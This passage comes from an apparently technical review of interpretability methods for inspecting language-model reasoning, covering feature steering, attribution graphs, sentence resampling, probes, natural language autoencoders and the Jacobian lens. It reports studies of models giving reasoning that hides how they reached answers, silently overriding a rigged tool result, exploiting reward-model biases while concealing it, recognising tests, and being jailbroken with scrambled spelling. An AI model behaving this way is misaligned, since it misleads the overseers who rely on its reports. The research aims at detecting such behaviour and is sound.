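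Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving their steering. A sparse feature or dense direction that reliably signals a stage of reasoning may therefore be poor at producing it. Word counts did almost as well as the best detectors, so the detection part of the benchmark requires little more than recognising vocabulary.

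Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be the problem. The automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label will fail the test even if it steers well towards something else.

Jørgensen and Hansen pursued this point in a partial rebuttal. They used the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as topics and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They then removed features with little direct influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B at strengths between 100 and 575, chosen separately for each feature. For several sites, the steering scores came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but stayed below prompting. The matches also steered well without the filter for direct influence, so accurately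 describing when a feature is active did help to find features with the expected effect.

The result shows that the dictionaries contain features that steer far better than AxBench suggested, but it does not settle how they compare with dense vectors. Broad topics such as baseball are easier to work into a text than many of AxBench's concepts, and the prompting scores rose too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench drew on a broad sample of labels. They also reused AxBench's scores for the dense methods instead of making new vectors for their own topics. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the choice of strength probably explains little of the improvement.

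Prompting remains the strongest method for controlling a model, but it matters less for inspecting one because a successful prompt reveals nothing about the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in production. They think it is useful for checking labels, since a label derived from one collection of texts may describe a peculiarity of that collection. The label becomes more credible when clamping the feature makes the model write about the topic in other contexts.

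## Tracing how features pass information between stages

Changing a feature can show that it affects the text, but not what activated it or how its effect reached the output. In the train problem, a doubt feature might be active at the full stop after "12:30" because earlier features responded to the mistake in "2 hours 50 minutes", or because the model had just finished a calculation. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers draw a graph whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones.

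According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Marks and colleagues used sparse feature circuits, an early method of this kind, to study how models make verbs agree with their subjects. Circuit tracing is a newer method from the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a separate "attribution graph" for each token they want to explain, whereas most earlier work looked for the parts of a model that serve a whole task.

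Researchers also use transcoders instead of SAEs. With SAEs, a feature before an MLP affects a feature after the MLP through thousands of non-linear neurons. The effect depends on everything else that is active, so researchers have to estimate it. Transcoder features replace those neurons, so the link between two features becomes a fixed weight.

### Building a replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

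The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed those steps into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph hides that process.

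Putting the predicted outputs in place of all the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were very easy to predict. That is too inaccurate to explain any particular token. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with three adjustments:

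- attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, keep the values they had in the original model;
- the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide also stay fixed;
- an error term at each token and layer adds back whatever the transcoder failed to predict.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A dictionary with random directions would match just as well, but most of its graph would consist of error terms.

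### Edges that add up

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = strength of the source feature × weight between the two features

When two features are at the same token, the weight between them measures how closely the directions the source writes line up with the direction the target reads. When they are at different tokens, the source's contribution also passes through attention heads, which now only multiply it by fixed numbers.

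Suppose that the doubt feature at the full stop after "12:30" receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number of hours | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Converting units | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Answer already given | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 25% |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 | 12.5% |

The edges add up to 2, which is the doubt feature's strength if its threshold is below 2. The graph therefore accounts for all of the feature's activity, including the part from an uninterpreted error term. The last column gives each edge's absolute value as a share of the sum of the absolute values, which is 4.

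A full graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one.

### Pruning and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the doubt feature supplies half of the input to the output "Wait", then the "decimal number of hours" feature has an influence of 0.375 × 0.5, or about 19%, along that path. With all the shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

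B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that supply about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters is that the word starts with D. Grouping takes considerable work and judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to automate part of it.

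The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to change features in that model and compare the results with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse a feature's strength, for example from 2 to −2, because setting it to zero often changes the output too little. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and both choices make a visible effect more likely.

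Some of the agreement is also automatic. The tests hold attention fixed and use the same weights as the graph, so a direct edge is almost certain to hold. The informative results are changes in the model's output and effects that pass through several features. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. That is high enough to help choose which features to test, but researchers still need to run the tests.

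### An answer worked out backwards

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to compare Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation. In one problem, Haiku had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, which it can't do directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4, and presented this as an ordinary step in the calculation.

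Lindsey and colleagues traced the token "8" back through the graph to features for the "4" in the user's hint and for the 5 by which Haiku was about to multiply. These fed into features for dividing by 5, and then into features that promote "8". Haiku had apparently divided the suggested answer by 5 to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, and the researchers found no sign that it had calculated a cosine. The true cosine, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8, so checking the number would not have revealed how Haiku got it.

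To test this reading, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64. Changing the hint in that problem did not change its final answer.

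Changing the hint is probably the most convincing of these tests, and it requires no features. It shows that the answer depends on the hint. The graph adds an explanation of how, through a division that never appears in the text. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work on a trace that nobody already suspected.

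Addition gives a milder case of disagreement. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over. The graph had two parallel paths. One approximated the sum as near 92, the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. Haiku's explanation is partly right because the graph contains the sum of 6 and 9, but the graph has no step that carries the 1.

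Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". Haiku then output 98, as if the numbers were about as large as before but both ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91. The tests therefore support the separation into two paths better than they support the exact role of each feature.

### What the graphs miss

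Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and the published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those examples, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model does.

Part of the loss comes from the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues scored the graph for one sample prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph's completeness score was 0.80, which means that error terms supplied 20% of the input to its nodes, weighted by the nodes' influence. Its replacement score was 0.61, which means that 39% of the influence on the output, traced back along every path, began at error terms rather than at words in the prompt. The error share is larger by this measure because a long path has more chances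 to include an error term. With ordinary transcoders, the completeness score was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

Those scores are for an ordinary sentence and a small model. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model's largest dictionary and 21.7% for Haiku's, so Haiku's graphs may well be less complete. In one extreme case, someone scrambled the spelling of a harmful request to get it past Haiku's safeguards. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused.

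Fixing the attention patterns also hides how the model chose which earlier words to attend to. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". Researchers already knew from simpler models that an attention head does this by attending to the word that came after the earlier "Aunt", but the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option without showing how the model had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

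The same gap affects the cosine example, because the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint. The gap could matter even more for backtracking. In step 4 of the train problem, the model returns to the travel time it calculated in step 2. A graph could show that information from step 2 reached step 4, but not why the model went back to it.

Attribution graphs also normally include only active features, so they are poorly suited to explaining why a model expressed no doubt about a wrong answer. The reason may be that other features kept a doubt feature inactive. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Haiku suppress features for being unable to answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A similar study of reasoning could compare two traces that contain the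 same mistake, only one of which later corrects it.

The local replacement model may respond to changes differently from the original model, even though the two match before the change. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancy grew considerably from layer to layer, which makes long chains of features less trustworthy than short ones.

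### One graph for each token

An attribution graph explains a single forward pass, in which the model produces one token. The graph can include features at earlier tokens, but it treats the preceding text as given. A graph for "Wait" in the train problem could trace back to "2 hours 50 minutes", but explaining why the model wrote "50" would require another graph.

Making the graphs is no longer the main obstacle. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that builds them for open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses this library, reports that one graph takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Its graphs include only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

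Reasoning traces are much longer than the prompts in most circuit studies. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that averaged 4,208 tokens. Making a graph for every token, at one or two minutes each, would take 70 to 140 hours per trace. With 100 active features per token, a graph for the last token could have about 420,000 feature nodes, and a limit of 7,500 would keep fewer than 2% of them. Reading the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, an experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture in a single graph within one to two hours.

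One way to reduce the number of graphs is to make one for each step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this to check written reasoning, following the strongest connections backwards from the output at each step. But the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so a researcher would still need to know which sentences to examine.

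### Measuring which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance without using features or activations. They delete the sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue from that point 100 times. They do the same with the sentence left in place. If the final answers differ, the sentence matters. They express the difference as

importance of S = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

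where the sum runs over all final answers a, p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without sentence S, and q(a) is the share with it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose 90% of the continuations of the train problem reach 12:10 and 10% reach 12:30 when step 3 ("Wait, is 2.5 hours really 2 hours 50 minutes?") is included. Without it, 40% reach 12:10 and 60% reach 12:30. The step's importance is 0.4 ln (0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln (0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A sentence that made no difference would score 0.

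If the model restates the deleted sentence in other words, the continuation reveals little about what happens without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations whose first sentence differs enough in meaning from the original.

The analysis covered ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence on the final answer than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. The sample is small and leaves out easy problems, on which most sentences would probably have close to zero influence.

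An older approach gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations rank highest because the forced answer changes as soon as the model has worked out a result. But the plan may already have made that calculation inevitable, and only resampling counts this effect towards the plan's importance.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, and its chance of reaching the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance of success rises sharply. The model eventually reaches the correct answer, 19, and later explains that its first attempt had counted a leading zero. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence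 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

Resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance when a later sentence would have had the same effect. If the model would usually notice the error in the travel time a few sentences later, step 3 will score low even though it triggered the correction in this trace. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The method also takes a lot of compute, since testing all 144 sentences of an average trace would require about 14,400 continuations.

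### Looking at attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the attention patterns that circuit tracing holds fixed. They found "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads tend to attend more to sentences containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of earlier work. However, the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiments (rank correlation 0.22). A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

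In a causal test, researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary-digit problem, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 bits (sentence 12) to the model's statement that its two answers disagree (sentence 43), and linked that statement to its return to the discrepancy (sentence 65). These links map how stages depend on one another, which a graph for one token can't do. But blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and across all traces the results agreed only weakly with resampling (a rank correlation of 0.20).

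These methods locate dependencies between sentences without identifying what information passes between them. Sentence 43 might depend on sentence 12 because of the number 20, the decision to recheck it, or both.

### Attribution graphs for reasoning models

Researchers have begun to use attribution graphs to study what happens inside the important sentences. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs from features that describe only what reasoning training changed in a base model. The base model's own computation only connects these features, so the graphs don't have to explain everything the base and reasoning models share.

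One of the graphs explains why the reasoning model writes "Wait" and supports Ward and colleagues' finding that reasoning training makes new use of directions already present in the base model. Similar graphs appeared in other places where the model wrote "Wait", including the middle of its reasoning and a case where a typing error in the prompt seemed to confuse it. This consistency suggests a general mechanism for starting to backtrack. It also means the graph may explain how the model comes to write "Wait" better than it explains what prompted the doubt, since a typing error and a wrong calculation have little in common.

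*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) comes closer to combining the two approaches. It applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a reasoning trace and builds a compact graph for each sentence to detect written reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. Selecting tokens makes long traces manageable, but the graphs still come from a transcoder-based replacement model.

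A researcher could use resampling to find a sentence that changes the final answer, then trace the sentence's first token to find the features that promoted that token. The researcher could then ablate those features in the original model, letting attention change, and resample from the same point to see whether the model still writes the sentence and how often it still reaches the same answer. Ablating equally strong features from elsewhere in the graph would show whether the effect was specific to the traced path.

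## Reading dense activations directly

An attribution graph can't show features that are missing from its dictionary. The dense activation has no such gaps, so researchers can try to read what the model represents about a reasoning step directly from it. They usually use a linear probe, which requires them to decide beforehand what to look for. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 avoid this requirement by translating the activation into words.

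### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w holds the weights and b is an offset. Suppose a probe for doubt has w = (−1, 2) and b = −1. For the activation (1.2, 1.6) at the full stop after "12:30", the sum is 1.0 and the probability of doubt is 0.73. For an activation of (1.2, 0.4), the sum is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20.

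To find the weights, a researcher needs activations with labels t, where 1 means that the property is present and 0 that it is absent. Training minimises

loss = −average of [t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and the second keeps the weights small. The researcher needs new labels for each new property but can reuse the activations.

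The labels determine what the probe measures. For a probe of correctness, the easiest label to collect is whether the trace's final answer is right, because a program can check that for thousands of problems. But step 2 of the train problem contains a mistake and the trace still gives the right time as its answer, so every step gets the label "correct". A probe trained on these labels estimates whether the model will eventually reach the right answer, perhaps by correcting its own mistake. A probe for whether the current step is right needs a label for each step, from a person or a strong language model.

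If the model nearly always solves easy problems, either probe could also predict correctness well just by recognising which problems are easy. Comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem removes this shortcut.

### Do features make better probes?

Although a sparse code adds no information to the activation, it might let a probe learn from fewer examples. If a dictionary already has a feature for living rooms, a probe on the sparse code might need only a handful of examples to find it, whereas a probe on the dense activation has thousands of weights to set. Yang and colleagues' step-level codes outperformed their dense inputs, though with the help of an extra trained layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea much more widely, using public dictionaries.

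They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The SAE probes used Gemma Scope dictionaries with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic-regression probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the dense activation and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

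With so many SAE probes to choose from, a few would beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To avoid counting these wins, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score before looking at the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected features to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tested four of these:

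- very few training examples, down to two;
- unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% of the examples positive;
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped;
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language or name cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

Under some of these conditions, the procedure picked SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, but the average score did not improve meaningfully at any setting. Wrong labels and changed texts make validation scores unreliable, so in those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe with dense logistic regression. The SAE probe often did worse when the texts changed.

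The study shows, across an unusually broad set of tasks, that adding SAE probes to existing dense probes should bring no average gain. The small drop under normal conditions doesn't show that SAE probes are harmful, because adding any mediocre option gives the validation step another chance to pick a probe that scores well by luck but does worse on test data.

The features did help to explain some failures. For a task that involved recognising the phrase "living room", the researchers asked a language model to rank the probe's eight features by relevance. It ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for materials in scientific experiments last. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on changed texts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the probe needed all eight features, which makes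 sense only if the score fell. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find misleading patterns in the data sets, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data, SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found very effective and needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move from complete reverse-engineering towards methods judged by their performance on tasks tied to concrete safety goals.

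Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But AxBench also found dense probes to be among the best detectors, so the result does not depend on one group. All three studies test for properties that the researchers chose in advance, and probes can only test for such properties.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study.

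The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace that token's usual vector with the activation, scaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original. The loss is the average of

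‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and R(z) is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The error can't be backpropagated through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the researchers train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. They sample several descriptions of the same activation and reward each one according to how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation from it. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

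Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, which leaves 20–40% unexplained.

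The two copies could still have developed a private code, in which word choice carries information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions quickly led the researchers to the hypothesis that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. They checked this with an attribution graph, which supported it. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the question,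 and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result.

### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to extract checkable claims about the input text and judge them. The broad theme was right more often than the details. For example, a description for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

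Training can reward such errors because the name of a wrong but related source still helps the reconstructor infer that the text concerns Korean history. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, followed by related false ones and then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claim in a given description is false. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

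All of these checks concern what the input text contains, so they can't test a claim about the model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer might add inferences that the activation does not contain. This is a serious problem for reasoning traces. Suppose the activation after step 2 of the train problem encodes "2.5 hours" and "2 hours 50 minutes". The verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could detect the mismatch and write that the answer looks wrong, even if the model under study had not detected it. A linear probe has much less capacity to make such an inference.

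Editing a description and steering the model with the result partly checks whether the description is accurate. The researchers took a description of an activation from the middle of a rhyming poem, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" (and changed related words to match), and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the planned rhyme in about half of the attempts. This shows that the model uses something close to what the edited words describe, but not that the rest of the description is accurate.

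### Auditing with descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive. Its training included invented documents about biases in reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. A Claude model acting as an automated investigator had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

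Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data found the cause 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

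This is a real advantage, although the investigators still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The comparison favours the NLA in two ways. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so it had already been trained on the invented documents, whereas the SAE was trained only on general text. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The choice of layer mattered too, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. When investigators could search the documents used in the model's initial training, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

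A second application is detecting signs that a model treats its situation as a test. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for real conversations.

These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the whole transcript if a language model judged any of the 50 descriptions to show awareness. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description, this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as relative. The relative pattern is convincing because the rate generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model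 towards representing its situation as a test. The method also missed cases in a blackmail scenario, where it found less awareness than the model had expressed in its own text.

### Words that an activation makes more likely

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. It produces a ranked list of single words and doesn't need a second language model.

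If an experimenter slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, the change spreads through the later layers and alters the final activations at that token and the ones after it. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this spread for small changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts and over many pairs of tokens:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

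To read an activation h, the method computes Jh, normalises it and multiplies it by the model's final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what the activation generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses a concept in one context.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to h. This fails if later layers change the direction that represents a word. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" along (1, 0), later layers move it to (0, 1), and the final matrix scores "spider" along (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "spider" a score of zero at the middle layer. The Jacobian lens accounts for the later layers' average effect, so it measures "spider" along (1, 0) and detects it.

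The method resembles a feature dictionary. It assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, and Gurnee and colleagues often describe an activation as a sum of at most 25 of these directions, with no negative strengths. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Unlike dictionary features, the directions are not trained to reconstruct activations, and each is already labeled with its token. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never explains more than 10% of the variance, which would be a very poor score for an SAE. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small part holds the information the model can report and reason with, and they compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

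### Steps that the model never writes

The most relevant tests use questions with an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping only the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

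Swapping the intermediate words typically took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth, so the model does seem to use "spider" to find "8". In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

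Another experiment suggests that most of the variance in a direction read by a dense probe may have little direct effect on the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, with the J-space part holding about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended for 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so for 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space components at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

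Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output. Even so, most of the direction used by an accurate detector had little independent effect on the answer. A probe can therefore detect an intermediate step very well from information that the model hardly uses for the next step.

The J-space does not contain all of a model's processing. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If a reasoning model writes "Wait" out of habit after every unit conversion, the cause might not appear in the lens.

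Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, made the model much worse at multi-step problems that it had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, the damage was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. The lens may therefore reveal less about the arithmetic in a long trace than about decisions that the trace leaves out.

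There is a hint of such a decision in their experiments with forced answers. When they made Sonnet 4.5 begin its response by choosing an option it normally rejects, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when the choice was one it prefers. The model still argued for the forced choice in 88% of cases, so an objection in the activations is evidently not enough to make a model backtrack.

The standard lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A list containing "wrong", "hours" and "minutes" would also not show which of the model's claims is wrong. *J-Space*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, presents a small reproduction on an open model, but the main evidence comes from Anthropic's own models.

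### Dense readings and features compared

| Method | Labels needed | Discovery of the unexpected | Fixed vocabulary for comparing steps | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A set for each property | No | Yes, for the chosen properties | High, on new labelled examples |
| Natural language autoencoder | None, but training starts from written summaries | Yes | No | Low |
| Jacobian lens | None | Yes, for single-word concepts | Yes, the model's tokens | Fairly high, by swapping words |
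| Feature dictionary | None to train; some to match features to stages | Yes, if it learned the feature | Yes, within one dictionary | Moderate |

The clearest example of the value of discovery is a fault that Anthropic found in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Researchers would be unlikely to collect labels for that property in advance.

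Free text is much less convenient for comparing steps. To find out whether doubt is more common after calculations than after plans, a researcher needs the same measurement at every step of many traces. A feature or probe provides one number per token. NLA descriptions vary in wording even for the same activation, so the researcher has to build a grader to sort them into categories. For awareness of tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions, but a study of doubt would need a separate grader and check. Jacobian lens labels are easier to compare across layers than features are, because a word such as "spider" is the same label at every layer, while a number such as 4395 identifies a feature only within one dictionary.

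Compute also limits the comparison. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 4,208-token trace (the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study) would take about 2.1 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts beyond about ten thousand tokens impractical. Once set up, the other three methods need only a few matrix multiplications per token.

A probe is the easiest to check because its predictions can be scored on held-out labelled examples. A feature's strength is also exact, but its label may be too broad, and absorption may keep the feature inactive where the label applies. With the lens, the experimenter can swap one word for another and predict the effect on the answer. Only this swap provides evidence about causes.

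### The case for features as a discovery tool

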